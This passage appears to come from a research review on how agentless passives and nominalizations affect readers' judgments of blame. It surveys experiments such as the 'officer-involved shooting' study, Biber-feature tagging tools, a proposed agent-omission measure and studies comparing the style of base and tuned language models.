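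The finding has held up well in English. *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated the first two experiments with adults in the United States and students in Croatia. In the first American experiment, the groups differed by 0.58 standard deviations on blame and 0.47 on payment, close to the original 0.53 and 0.52. The Croatian results were mixed, with a difference in blame of only 0.18 standard deviations and no difference in payment in either experiment. *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'* (Sudo, Durant and colleagues, 2019), a smaller study, also found an effect of wording on American undergraduates.

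These replications all use the same kind of story, so they can't show how widely the effect applies. Posavec (2023), in *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja* (a Croatian master's thesis on language and blame for accidents), wrote 13 new stories and tested them on 462 people. The wording changed judgments of blame in four of the stories and never changed the punishment. The difference from the English results may be due to Croatian, which usually forms such intransitives with a reflexive pronoun, or to the stories. If it is due to the stories, the restaurant fire is unusually likely to produce the effect, and the English results may not extend to other subjects.

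Posavec also describes an experiment by Birk and Kausel in a more institutional setting, where a manager's mistake led to unfair bonuses. People who read a version with the manager as agent thought the manager's conduct less fair and said they would be more likely to write a complaint. An assistant's summary of an official decision could similarly affect whether someone relying on it decides to complain.

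### When naming the agent misleads

One case suggests that a clause with an agent can mislead, although critical linguists tend to treat it as the honest version. Fausey and Boroditsky mention a Spanish-speaking suspect in California who described an accident as "se me cayó", roughly "she fell from me". An interpreter translated this as "I dropped her", which is normal English. According to Posavec, the police officer took the translation as an admission of guilt.

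The other case is US Forest Service guidance on reporting the causes of wildfires, which told investigators to use active verbs when identifying causes. Posavec cites a critique by Vesel, who argues that this makes investigators more likely to blame individuals for an accident and overlook the conditions in which those people were working. "The crew leader misread the wind" has a clear agent, but it could draw attention away from another, such as an agency that had sent the crew out without a forecast.

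In an experiment by Wang and McGlone, also described by Posavec, people who read an apology that named an agent judged the behavior less harmful and less intentional, and the apology more regretful, than people who read one that didn't. An institution that wants people to think well of it might therefore do better to name itself when it apologizes.

### Experiments with passives and "officer-involved shootings"

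Henley, Miller and Beazley (1995), in *Syntax, Semantics, and Sexual Violence*, classified 1,501 verbs from news stories and found that journalists used the passive more often for both rape and murder than for a set of comparison verbs. Further work suggested that the cause might be how negative the verbs were rather than anything particular to violence against women. A later study, *Double standards in sentence structure*, found that writers used more passives about domestic violence when the perpetrator was male, a difference that the negativity of the verbs would not explain.

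Henley and colleagues then had 54 students read mock news reports of rape, battery, robbery and murder. After reading passive versions, the men judged the victims less harmed and the perpetrators less responsible, but the women did not. With so few participants, a result found in only one sex could easily be chance.

A far larger experiment found no clear effect of the passive. In *Officer-Involved*, Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025) gave 2,402 adults in the United States a short news story about a real police killing, with the identifying details removed. The headline and the account of the killing came in four versions: an active verb, a passive with a "by" phrase, an agentless passive with the phrase "officer-involved shooting", and the intransitive verb "died" with the same phrase.

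Readers of the passive with a "by" phrase did not differ significantly from readers of the active version on any of the main questions: whether the officer was morally responsible, and whether the police department or the law should penalize the officer. Taken together, the two versions without an explicit agent lowered the share of people who held the officer morally responsible by 9 percentage points, or 13 percent. Support for penalties from the department fell by 7 percent and support for legal penalties by 8 percent. The estimated effects were smaller when the story mentioned that the dead man was reportedly armed, but the experiment couldn't establish that this difference was real.

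In Trew's example, *The Guardian* wrote "Police shoot 11 dead" and *The Times* wrote "shot dead by police", almost exactly the contrast that made no detectable difference in these results. If American readers in 2022 are any guide, the grammar of the two headlines probably mattered little, and Trew's case depends more on the next day's "were killed" and "loss of life".

At the end of the survey, Moreno-Medina and colleagues asked people to retell the story in their own words, and assistants coded about half of the answers. The table gives the approximate results. Each figure in the last three rows is the figure for the active version plus the estimated difference.

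| Headline | Retelling says that an officer shot or killed the man | Retelling uses the active voice | Retelling has no agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A police officer killed a 52-year-old man" | 92% | 73% | 7% |
| "A 52-year-old man was killed by a police officer" | 91% | 59% | 9% |
| "A 52-year-old man was killed in an officer-involved shooting" | 90% | 46% | 19% |
| "A 52-year-old man died in an officer-involved shooting" | 76% | 38% | 29% |

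The first column of figures is the best evidence that some readers lose information. Among people who read that the man "died", about one in four did not say that an officer had shot or killed him. Some of them may have known and not bothered to mention it, but most people who read the other versions, which were of similar length, did mention it. Nearly everyone who read that the man "was killed" reported that an officer did it, even though the headline only implied it. Moreno-Medina and colleagues conclude that the agentless passive probably changes how people respond to the facts rather than whether they know them. If so, leaving out the agent could affect readers' judgment even when they can work out who it was.

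The experiment can't isolate the effect of nominalization. "Officer-involved shooting" is a noun phrase that doesn't specify who shot whom, but it appears only in the two versions that also drop the agent from the main verb. No version used the phrase with a named agent, as in "A police officer killed a man in an officer-involved shooting", or used an agentless passive without the phrase. Moreno-Medina and colleagues had a good reason to leave out the second, since readers of "A man was killed" wouldn't have known that the police were involved. Still, their summary attributes to nominalizations an effect that they measured only in combination with a missing agent.

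The same confusion appears in the terms people use. Journalists call this style the "exonerative tense", though it isn't a tense. *Officer-Involved Shootings* (Conklin, 2022) studies the phrase in its title as an example of "passive language", though the phrase contains no passive verb. Mixing the devices does little harm in a complaint about police press offices, but it matters a great deal for language models, because nominalization is the habit critics most often count and none of these experiments tested it alone. Comparing "The council's cut left her short" with "The cut left her short" would test whether dropping the agent from a noun matters. Comparing "The council's cut" with "The council cut her benefits" would test the noun itself.

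### Concealment without a motive

Critical linguists usually wrote about institutions with something to protect. The Rhodesian police had killed people, and the British government had reasons to present global competition as a fact of nature. No employer's reputation is at stake when a language model writes a student's essay, but the argument can still apply because readers respond to wording. The experiments didn't depend on the writer's intentions, since Fausey and Boroditsky had nothing to gain by protecting Mrs. Smith.

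Even the original critics didn't claim that a writer needs a motive to write this way. Fowler and his co-authors discussed a writer of regulations who used "take responsibility" rather than "be responsible for", and denied that the writer had started with one form and deliberately changed it to the other. Billig says his colleagues wrote as they did out of habit, because complicated passives and technical nouns come easily in the academic style they were used to.

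People can also leave out an agent for reasons that have little to do with protecting anyone. Hilton, who studied descriptions of rape and sexual assault, reports several explanations from another researcher for agentless writing about domestic violence. The wording may be less vivid and so less upsetting. Writers may think that social norms share the blame with the man who committed the violence. Or they may fear that readers will find a sentence with a male agent hostile to men. A model trained for neutrality might also learn to avoid giving offense.

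Wording can reflect a judgment as well as cause one. In the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, Fausey and Boroditsky found guilty verdicts in 65 percent of killing cases where the word "killed" appeared and 56 percent of those where "died" appeared. Witnesses may have said "killed" when the evidence was stronger. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, people who watched an event and thought its outcome was intentional more often used transitive verbs to describe it. Bohner (2001) treats passives in people's writing about rape as a possible sign of how responsible they think the victim was. A missing agent may therefore be evidence of what a human writer believes. A model may have no such belief, in which case a reader who infers one would mistake a habit of style for a judgment about the case.

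American television news offers the closest parallel to a model that picks up a style from its sources. Moreno-Medina and colleagues examined about 193,000 stories from 2013 to 2019 and compared police killings with civilian gun homicides in which a suspect had been identified. They found at least one passive, nominalization, intransitive or missing agent in 35.6 percent of stories about police killings and 28.8 percent of stories about civilian homicides. The gap was about twice as large when the person killed was not reported to be armed. In the experiment, wording also seemed to have the most effect in those cases.

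The gap was much the same at stations with conservative and liberal owners or audiences, which counts against the idea that stations were protecting the police. The police department's own account did predict the wording. For six departments, the researchers matched official reports of 60 killings with the coverage that followed. The more often the official reports lacked an explicit agent, the more often the news did too, and the link was stronger at local stations. This correlation doesn't prove that journalists copied the wording, since some incidents are harder to describe than others. If they did, journalists with no wish to protect the police could still have repeated wording that a department chose for that purpose.

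The retellings show the same thing on a small scale. People with no stake in the case repeated the grammar they had read a few minutes earlier, and after reading the "died" version, 29 percent left out the agent. Similarly, a model summarizing a police statement may keep "officer-involved shooting" because the phrase is in the source. The reader then gets wording that suits the department, even though the model has no stake in it. A base model could do this as easily as a preference-trained one.

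Critics of newspapers can argue from selective omission. If journalists name civilian killers but leave out police officers in comparable cases, somebody's sympathies or sources are probably affecting the result. This argument wouldn't apply to a language model that dropped agents at the same rate whatever the topic. Its omissions could still do more harm in some cases than others, since a reader loses little when a recipe omits the cook but a good deal when a letter omits the office that stopped a payment.

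The size of any effect on a model's readers is also unknown. The experiments dealt mostly with accidents and violence, where readers had an individual to blame, and the participants had no reason to think that a machine had written the text. If people draw conclusions from a writer's choice of words, they might draw weaker ones when they know the writer is a program. Or they might trust a program more than a police spokesman, because they assume it is impartial.

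## How to measure missing agents

Most comparisons of human and model prose start from a list of 67 grammatical features that the linguist Douglas Biber compiled for *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988). The list includes agentless passives and nominalizations, so a researcher can use an existing program to count both in thousands of texts. These counts measure constructions, so measuring missing agents takes a further step.

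### Biber's features and dimensions

Biber studied how English varies between speech and writing and across kinds of text. According to the University of Bamberg's *Dimensions of English*, he used about 500 written texts from 15 genres, 87 spoken texts, and a set of personal and professional letters. He counted the features in each text, then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find groups of features that tend to rise and fall together. For example, contractions, "I" and "you" are common in conversation and rare in official documents. Biber interpreted each group as a dimension of variation. A feature's loading on a dimension, usually a number between −1 and 1, shows how closely it varies with the rest of the group.

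To place a new text on a dimension, a researcher counts how often each feature occurs per 1,000 words, then standardizes each rate by subtracting the feature's average rate in a reference collection and dividing by the standard deviation. This keeps very common features from swamping rare ones. If nominalizations averaged 20 per 1,000 words with a standard deviation of 10, a text with 40 per 1,000 would get a value of 2. The dimension score is the sum of the values for features with positive loadings minus the sum for those with negative loadings (Arnold, 2026, *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style*).

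Nominalizations and agentless passives belong to different dimensions. Nominalizations load on Dimension 3 (0.36), which runs from texts that spell out what they refer to, such as official documents, to texts that depend on the situation, such as sports commentary. Agentless passives load on Dimension 5 (0.43), which runs from abstract to non-abstract style. The name of Dimension 5 is a little misleading, since its features do not include the abstract nouns that critics complain about.

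So "institutional register" covers two dimensions that can vary separately. Official documents score high on both, but academic prose and press reviews score similarly on Dimension 3 (both between 4 and 5) and differently on Dimension 5, where academic prose scores above 5 and press reviews score between 0 and 1. A language model could likewise move toward official documents on one dimension and away from them on the other. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) reports that most of the models tested did. Anyone who says that a model's prose has become more institutional needs to specify which features they mean.

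Dimensions 1 and 5 don't completely separate agentless passives from noun-heavy prose. Agentless passives also load on Dimension 1, at −0.39, almost as strongly as they do on Dimension 5. Dimension 1 contrasts involved, conversational language with dense, informational language, and ordinary nouns and long words are on the informational side with the passives. A text full of nouns will therefore often, but not always, have more passives too.

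A dimension score is also poor evidence about any one of its features. A text can score high on Dimension 3 because it has few adverbs of time and place, even if it has a typical number of nominalizations. Sources also differ on which end of the dimension is positive. The University of Bamberg's charts give official documents a high positive score on Dimension 3, while Arnold and Milička and colleagues treat explicit reference as the negative end. For questions about agents, the rates of the separate features are more informative than the dimension scores.

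### What the taggers count

The program pseudobibeR, a widely available package for the statistical language R, can produce these counts. It applies rules to labels from another program, spaCy or udpipe, which marks each word's part of speech and its grammatical relation to other words. The package's description on CRAN, the main archive of R packages, includes the caveat that its scripts are "not really taggers".

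Under the rules in *R/parse_functions.R*, a nominalization is any noun that ends in "-tion", "-ment", "-ness" or "-ity", or in the plural of one of these, unless it is on a list of exceptions. The rules find "reduction" but miss "decision", "closure", "refusal" and "cut". They also count "the council's reduction" and "the reduction" the same way, although only the second leaves out the agent.

The suffix rule could distort a comparison between people and models. Most of the nouns it finds are long words of Latin origin. If people tend to write "the cut" where a model writes "the reduction", the program will count more nominalizations for the model, even though the two differ only in vocabulary.

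For passives, the program finds the auxiliary verb, such as "were" in "were cut", and checks the second and third words after it. If either is "by", the program counts the clause as a passive with a "by" phrase, and otherwise as agentless. This causes errors in both directions. "The benefits were cut in May by the council" counts as agentless because "by" comes one word too late. "The benefits were cut by a tenth" counts as having a "by" phrase, though a tenth isn't an agent. "The benefits cut in May" has no auxiliary, so the program counts it under another feature.

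Udpipe, the program that supplies the labels, can make mistakes. The package's test file, *test features*, includes an agentless passive that udpipe doesn't detect, and the developers note in a comment that the reason is unclear.

Neurobiber is much faster and has different weaknesses. Alkiek and colleagues trained it to predict whether each of 96 features is present in a stretch of 100 tokens, and they tested it against labels from an older rule-based program, BiberPlus. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that match BiberPlus with the share of BiberPlus's detections that it finds, is 0.986 for agentless passives and 0.995 for nominalizations. Reproducing any mistakes that BiberPlus makes consistently would also raise these scores, so they don't show how often a linguist would agree with either program.

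Neurobiber also records only presence or absence. It processes up to 512 tokens at a time and marks a feature as present in a longer text if it detects it in any part. A 500-token text with one agentless passive therefore gets the same result as one with ten. This suits short social media posts, for which counts are unstable, but it could hide a large difference between longer texts.

Few developers have checked their taggers against human judgment one feature at a time. Le Foll and Shakir, in *The Multi-Feature Tagger of English (MFTE)*, did this for their own program, reviewing 61,154 tags in 60 British and American texts. About 97 percent of the feature tags were correct, but passives with "get", as in "he got sacked", were among the least accurate features. They also report other researchers' checks of the program that Biber uses, which is not publicly available. In one check on academic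 writing, every selected feature was more than 90 percent accurate except nominalizations. In another, on the highly institutional prose of state laws, agentless passives were among the features with much lower accuracy. Nominalizations and agentless passives are the two features that matter most for measuring missing agents.

Programs also count different things under similar names. *PASS Agentless passives*, a web page that compares several programs' rules, shows that MFTE tags a past participle after a form of "be", whereas pybiber, a Python counterpart of pseudobibeR, finds the passive auxiliaries and then makes exclusions. MFTE's basic feature set has no separate category for passives with a "by" phrase. Two studies can therefore report different numbers of "passives" because only one of them counts phrases like "were cut by the council".

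### Why counts per thousand words mislead

Even a perfect tagger would not measure missing agents, because context can identify the agent of an agentless passive. One of the University of Bamberg's examples, from an official document about dentists and surgeons, reads in part "347 candidates were examined by the Surgical Section, 321 of whom were approved". "Were approved" is an agentless passive, but a reader can be fairly sure that the Surgical Section did the approving, since it had just examined the candidates.

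The number of missing agents should also be divided by the number of actions that people or institutions take in a text, not by the number of words. Suppose two texts of 1,000 words each contain ten agentless passives whose agents the reader can't identify. One text describes 50 actions by people or institutions, and the other, mostly about the weather, describes 12. Both have the same rate per 1,000 words, but the agent is missing from a fifth of the actions in the first and from most of those in the second. Le Foll and Shakir make a similar point about verbs, and their program can report present-tense verbs as a percentage of finite verbs (those that carry tense) instead of per 100 words.

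The counts also depend on the kind of text, since a user who asks for safety regulations will get more passives than one who asks for a story. And they miss other ways to leave out an agent, such as intransitive verbs, inanimate subjects and short nouns like "cut".

### The agent-omission rate

A better measure would count events. Among events that had a human or institutional agent, the agent-omission rate is the share whose agent is neither stated nor recoverable. It is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has yet tested it on a large collection of texts.

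The two paragraphs below describe the same eight events.

Version A: "In April the council reviewed Maria's file. Her housing benefit was cut in May, and she was sent a letter two weeks later. She appealed. Her payslips had been lost, so the tribunal asked for copies. She supplied them within a week, and in August her appeal was upheld."

Version B: "Maria's file came up for review in April. Her housing benefit fell in May, and a letter arrived two weeks later. She appealed. Her payslips had gone missing, so the tribunal asked for copies. She supplied them within a week, and in August the tribunal upheld her appeal."

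| Event | Agent in Version A | Agent in Version B |
|---|---|---|
| The council reviewed the file | Stated | Not recoverable |
| The council cut the benefit | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
| The council sent a letter | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
| Maria appealed | Stated | Stated |
| Somebody lost the payslips | Not recoverable | Not recoverable |
| The tribunal asked for copies | Stated | Stated |
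| Maria supplied the copies | Stated | Stated |
| The tribunal upheld the appeal | Recoverable | Stated |

In Version A, readers cannot recover one of the eight agents (12.5 percent). In Version B, they cannot recover four of the eight (50 percent), even though it contains no passives.

A researcher who relied on Biber's counts of agentless passives and nominalizations would draw the opposite conclusion, that Version B is the less institutional text, although its readers never learn that the council was involved. Version A has four agentless passives in about 50 words, or roughly 80 per 1,000, and Version B has none. Neither version contains a noun that pseudobibeR would count as a nominalization, because "review" and "appeal" don't have the right endings.

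The example depends on a list of events drawn up in advance. Someone with only Version B might not realize that "fell" and "had gone missing" describe things people did. They would probably find six events with agents, two of those agents unrecoverable, and report a rate of 33 percent. Leaving out the payslips altogether, which is van Leeuwen's radical exclusion, would lower the rate further, because an event the text never mentions isn't counted. The remedy is to take the list of events from a source both texts share, such as a case file or an original article, and to report separately how many of them each text drops.

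Coders would also need rules for doubtful cases. "Officials" names a group but not an office, and "they" may not refer to anyone in particular. A British reader may know that councils administer housing benefit and so guess who acted in Version B. The rate as defined here doesn't count that agent as recoverable, because the knowledge comes from outside the text. Excluding outside knowledge makes coding more consistent, but the rate will overstate how much information well-informed readers lose.

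A single mention of an agent can change several results. If Version B opened with "Maria's file came up for review at the council", most readers would connect the council with the fall in her benefit and with the letter, and the rate would drop from 50 to 12.5 percent. Events in the same text are therefore not independent observations. A study of 100 texts with eight events each provides far less information than a study of 800 independent events, so its margins of error should be calculated by resampling whole texts.

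### Automating the count

Coding thousands of texts by hand would be slow, and existing language-processing tools can do some of the work.

The first step is parsing, which identifies the verbs, their subjects and any "by" phrases. It is subject to the same errors as the taggers. A parser will also miss events expressed as nouns, such as "review" in Version B, unless a separate list or program identifies them as events.

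Semantic role labeling then identifies who did what to whom. Unlike a search for grammatical subjects, it gives the council the same role in "the council cut the benefit" and "the benefit was cut by the council". It works less well for nouns than for verbs, and it finds no agent in "her benefit fell" because the verb "fall" doesn't take one. In "a review cut her benefit", it will probably label the review as the agent.

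Coreference resolution links different expressions for the same person or thing, such as "Maria" and "she". This helps identify stated agents, but omitted agents are harder to recover because there is no word to link. In Version A, nothing in "was cut" refers to the council, so a program has to infer that the council made the cut from what councils do after reviewing a file. A program that always chose the most recently named institution would do well on this paragraph but badly on one about a dispute between two institutions.

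An animacy check separates people and institutions from other subjects, so that "a review" isn't counted as an agent. The extended version of Le Foll and Shakir's program tags human nouns, but it relies on dictionary lists, and they haven't systematically tested its accuracy. A list also can't distinguish between two uses of the same word. "The school" is an institution in "the school expelled him" and a building in "the school burned down".

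Given a text and a list of events, a current language model could probably attempt all of these steps at once, and might infer missing agents better than older tools. But it might also infer too much. For example, it may use background knowledge of British benefits to mark the council as recoverable in Version B when nothing in the text points to it. A model might also score prose like its own more leniently, which would bias the comparison the measure is meant for.

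For these reasons, people would have to check a sample. Le Foll and Shakir's evaluation is a reasonable template. Annotators marked each tag as correct, incorrect or unclear, and the results include confidence intervals for features with more than 100 occurrences. Le Foll and Shakir criticize smaller evaluations that calculated accuracy from as few as three or four cases. Only 0.5 percent of their tags were unclear, but it is much harder to settle whether a reader can recover an agent than whether a verb is passive. At least two people should judge each event without knowing who or what wrote the text. They should also check human and model texts separately, since a program that misses more agents in one than in the other could make the two look different even if they weren't.

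### Controlling for register and content

A good measure still needs a fair comparison. One approach is to have a model continue a text that a person wrote and compare the result with the real continuation. Juzek and Ward did this with biomedical abstracts. Milička and colleagues did it with a collection of contemporary British English, giving each model the first 500 words of a text. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection that applies the same method to academic articles. The collection's creators took the first 1,000 words of each article, gave the models about half, and asked them for the next 500 words in the same style and tone. If any model failed to respond for an article, they removed the other models' versions too, so that all the models could be compared on the same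 1,227 articles.

People's style also changes within a text. In the British collection, the second parts were on average 1.5 points less "involved" on Dimension 1 than the first parts. Milička and colleagues therefore scale each model's average difference from the real continuation by the standard error of the difference between the two human parts. Coders looking for missing agents must read both parts, because if the opening names the council, a continuation can mention only "the cut" without leaving out anything the reader needs.

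Both base and tuned models can continue a text, which is an advantage of this method. The conditions differ slightly, though. Base models carried on with the text, but tuned models tended to summarize it or answer questions in it, so Milička and colleagues had to add an instruction to continue in the same style. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) also object, in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, that the opening already contains the patterns the model is supposed to produce. A model that copies them well may still write quite differently when a user asks it a question.

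The continuation may also describe different events from the original, and some events have more obvious agents than others. Researchers can hold the content fixed with round-trip translation, in which a model translates a human text into another language and back into English. Both versions should report the same events, so researchers can check them against a single list of events and identify the agents lost in translation.

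Translation can itself affect whether a sentence names an agent. Translators often keep a passive from the source text, which would hide a model's usual preferences. Differences between the languages may also lead a translator to add or remove an agent, as when the interpreter in California added one by turning "se me cayó" into "I dropped her". Using several languages, and running the same texts through a base model or an ordinary translation program, would help separate these effects from those of tuning.

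Asking a model to rewrite a text in English avoids using a second language, but the experiment can still end up measuring the style of the paraphrases the model learned from. Arnold compared 9,691 web documents with versions that two older models had rewritten to protect people's privacy by adding random noise to the choice of words. With less noise, one model's rewrites came closer to the original style. The other's stopped improving at a certain point, which Arnold attributes to the examples of paraphrase used in its training.

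Nieth and colleagues instead compared whole collections of texts within one register. The five registers were conversation, introductions to academic papers, instructions, stories and news. For each human text, they gave the model a description of the task and some details, such as a one-sentence summary of a news story, but not the text itself. They then represented each human and model text by its rates for Biber's 67 features and measured the distance between the two collections with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

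The calculation starts by giving each pair of texts a similarity score, close to 1 if their features are nearly the same and close to 0 if they are very different. Then:

MMD² = average similarity among human texts + average similarity among model texts − 2 × average similarity between human and model texts

If the average similarity were 0.6 among human texts, 0.7 among model texts and 0.55 between the two, the result would be 0.6 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.2. With the kind of similarity score Nieth and colleagues use, the true distance is zero only if the two sources have exactly the same distribution of features. The MMD can therefore reflect differences that a comparison of averages misses. If people write some reports with many passives and others with almost none, while a model always uses a moderate number, the average number of passives could match, but the true MMD would not be zero.

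Two samples of human writing differ a little by chance. To allow for this, Nieth and colleagues repeatedly drew two separate sets of human texts and measured the distance between them. With 600 texts in each set, the distance was usually no more than about 0.0025 in every register, and all seven tuned models they tested were farther from the human texts than that. Rewording the conversation prompts in several ways changed the distances but not the ranking of the models.

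This method's main weakness for measuring missing agents is that it combines 67 features into one number. A model could score far from human writers because it uses too few contractions, even if it names agents as often as they do. Nieth and colleagues had to go back to the separate features to find out what was different. The prompts are also a problem. The one for news allowed the model to add names and other facts if necessary, so when the prompt didn't identify who had made a decision, the model could either invent somebody or leave the agent out. Giving the model a full list of events and agents would make both unnecessary. Researchers could then apply the same statistic to the shares of agents in each text that are stated, recoverable and unrecoverable, and use the distance between sets of human texts as the baseline.

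## What tuned models do with nominalizations and passives

Several groups have counted nominalizations and passives in model-written texts, and their results only partly support the critics' complaint. GPT-4o wrote more nominalizations than people do but fewer agentless passives.

### GPT-4o compared with people

The figures for GPT-4o come from *Do LLMs write like humans?*, a 2025 article by Alex Reinhart, David West Brown and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. They had several models continue texts that people had begun, then used Biber's features to compare each continuation with the human one. The university summarizes the results in *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*. The models used nominalizations 1.5 to 2 times as often as people did, and present participial clauses 2 to 5 times as often. GPT-4o used agentless passives half as often as people did. Tuned models differed most from human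 writing.

The participial clauses have little to do with missing agents. The university's example from GPT-4o describes a fighter who, "leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows". Both participles take their agent, the fighter, from the main clause. A text full of such clauses may be tiresome, but it can still name every agent.

Nominalizations fit the complaint better, although Brown's software can't tell which of them leave out an agent. The halved rate of agentless passives is evidence against the most familiar version of the complaint, that assistants write like officials who say "mistakes were made", but it comes from only one model, GPT-4o. OpenAI hasn't released that model's base version, so outsiders can't tell whether tuning lowered the rate or the base model already used few passives. For passives, the result counts against claim 1 (that tuned models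 omit agents more often than people) and leaves open claim 2 (that they do so more often than their base models).

Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, also found that ChatGPT favored nouns over verbs, whereas people relied more on tense and other verb grammar. ChatGPT's style also varied less across registers than people's did. Markey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Dense and Disconnected*, compared a small set of ChatGPT texts in two genres with work by novice and published academic writers. The ChatGPT texts were denser in information, yet Markey and colleagues also describe them as "empty" and "fluffy". "Dense" here describes the grammar, so a passage can contain many nouns and still tell the reader very little.

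### Seven open models in five registers

Nieth and colleagues compared models and people within the same register to test whether GPT-4o's nouns simply reflect the kinds of text that people ask for. In conversation, academic introductions, instructions and news, all seven tuned models used nominalizations and present participial clauses more often than people did. In stories, all but the two Qwen 3 models did. The extra nominalizations therefore aren't confined to formal writing.

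All seven models also used longer words than people did in every register. This would fit a tendency to choose "reduction" over "cut", but using more nominalizations would also make the average word longer. Counting short nouns such as "cut" and "review" as well could separate these two explanations.

A nominalization can appear without hiding an agent. In one set of examples, a person and three of the models each began a story about a Jeep that turns up in a rooftop office. The person's opening contains no nominalizations. Google's Gemma 3 12B used two, "absurdity" and "negotiations", and Llama 3.3 70B used "construction", in the phrase "the *construction* crew that must have hauled it up here". Absurdity isn't an action, so it has no agent. The negotiations are part of the narrator's own work, and "construction" helps name the people who may have moved the Jeep. All three words still add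 to the nominalization count. They come from only two stories, though, and official letters would no doubt contain nominalizations that do hide the agent.

The halving of agentless passives in GPT-4o may not be typical. Nieth and colleagues list the features that all or nearly all of their models used more or less often than people did, and agentless passives aren't on the list. They did find that models often used more past participial clauses in stories. These clauses can leave out the agent, as passives can, but they are a separate feature on Biber's list. A low passive count could therefore miss some of the omitted agents.

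The researchers also tried showing the models up to three human texts from the same register before asking for a new one. This usually brought the models' overall style only slightly closer to people's, though Llama 3.1 8B improved a great deal in stories and news. The small effect on most of the models suggests that vague prompts don't fully explain why their style differs from people's.

Nieth and colleagues didn't test base models, because these tend not to follow instructions. They do suggest that tuning affects style. They point out that Apertus 70B, tuned on about 4 million examples, was closer to people in four of the five registers than Llama 3.3 70B, tuned on more than 10 million. This is weak evidence, because the two models also differed in their training text and type of preference training.

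### Base models and tuned models

Milička and colleagues included base models in their comparison of continued British texts. The 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human style overall. Its average shift was about as large as the difference between the first and second parts of one person's text. An older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, did especially well on Dimension 3, which includes nominalizations. Most of the other models shifted strongly on that dimension.

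The models' overall pattern, toward official documents on Dimension 3 and away from them on Dimension 5, fits the Carnegie Mellon results for GPT-4o, though features other than nominalizations and passives could have caused it. Nieth and colleagues note that in the Carnegie Mellon experiments too, the base version of Llama was much closer to people than the tuned one. There is therefore fairly good evidence that tuning moves a model's general style away from people's, but little evidence that it does so for agentless passives in particular.

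In one of the benchmark's comparisons, the chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo differed from a text-completion version mainly in fiction, including humor, mystery and romance. The differences were on the dimensions for involvement and narrative. Press and learned prose stayed fairly stable. If tuning caused these differences, it seems to change fiction most, and readers would be most likely to notice it there, where they least expect institutional prose.

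But Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) write in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, their paper on building the collection, that OpenAI had already tuned the completion version of GPT-3.5 to follow instructions. The comparison is therefore between two tuned models, and the difference in fiction may come from how the researchers prompted them or from details of their training that OpenAI hasn't published. The Llama pair does compare a base model with its tuned version, but the tuned version failed completely on some texts. Its scores for those texts were similar whatever the original was like, which looks more like a failure at the task than a change of style.

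The prompt alone can have a large effect on style. Milička and colleagues ran the GPT-3.5 chat model twice, once with a short instruction to continue the text and once with the long system prompt that OpenAI used in ChatGPT. The long prompt shifted the style of every genre by a large and fairly even amount. With it, GPT-3.5 wrote more like GPT-4o and other newer OpenAI models than it did like GPT-3.5 with the short instruction. Only the chat models needed an instruction, so the instruction may explain some of the gap between base and tuned models.

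Comparisons that use newer base models may err in the other direction, by underestimating what tuning does. Recent web pages may contain a lot of assistant prose, so a base model trained on them may have learned the style before any tuning. According to Milička and colleagues, davinci-002 was the last model in their set that wasn't trained on text from earlier language models. Llama 3.1 shows no obvious sign of the problem, since its base version did so well, but the problem will probably grow as more of the web comes from assistants.

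### News paragraphs from two generations of models

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared six base models from 2023 with six newer tuned models, including GPT-4o. Each model received a *New York Times* headline and the first three words of the article's opening paragraph, and had to complete the paragraph. A program based on a detailed, hand-built grammar of English then identified the constructions in every sentence.

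To measure variety, Gude and colleagues used the Shannon index, which ecologists use for the diversity of species:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of constructions that are of type i. If a collection of texts used four constructions equally often, H would be about 1.39. If one made up 85 percent and the other three 5 percent each, H would be about 0.59.

Journalists used the most varied constructions and the newer models used the least varied, with the 2023 base models in between. The newer models' sentences averaged about 26 to 30 tokens, compared with 22 for the journalists. About a third of the journalists' sentences had 15 tokens or fewer, compared with 1 to 4 percent of the newer models'. The newer models' sentences were also more regular, since the grammar program could analyze about 98 percent of them, compared with 95 percent of the journalists'.

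These scores measure variety, not the number of passives or nominalizations, and a model could score low by naming the agent in the same way in every sentence. The constructions the models used are more relevant. Newer models wrote more nouns with modifiers in front ("historical epics") and more participial phrases ("killing all on board"). Journalists wrote more proper names and measurements, and more clauses that attribute a statement with a verb such as "said". GPT-4o wrote very few quotations.

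Names and attributions are more direct evidence about agents than nominalizations are. "Critics said" is vague, but it tells the reader that somebody made the statement, and a paragraph without it may present the same statement as fact. Gude and colleagues think that newer models avoid specifics, possibly because developers trained them not to make things up. In this experiment, leaving out names was often the right choice, because a headline and three words rarely identify everyone involved in a story and a model that named them would have been guessing. The experiment doesn't show whether an assistant would use the names when summarizing a whole article that includes them.

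To illustrate a common type of noun, the researchers use a sentence that reads in part "a nine-year-old boy was fatally shot during an incident in Newark". It doesn't identify the shooter, and "incident" gives no further clue. A reporter might write the same sentence before the police had a suspect. To find out whether models write this way more often than reporters do, someone would have to give both the same facts.

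The experiment also can't separate tuning from other changes. The newer models were mostly larger and had learned from more text. They were also prompted to write several sentences as professional journalists, while the older models only continued the text. Gude and colleagues therefore leave the effect of tuning on variety to future work.

### A finding of no difference

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) concludes that base models and their tuned versions don't differ significantly in style, which seems to contradict the other findings. This would undermine claim 2 if it held for grammar, but Mahapatra didn't count nominalizations or passives. The 24 features are punctuation marks, lists and headers, words and stock phrases such as "robust" and "delve into", and tone words such as "perhaps" and "moreover".

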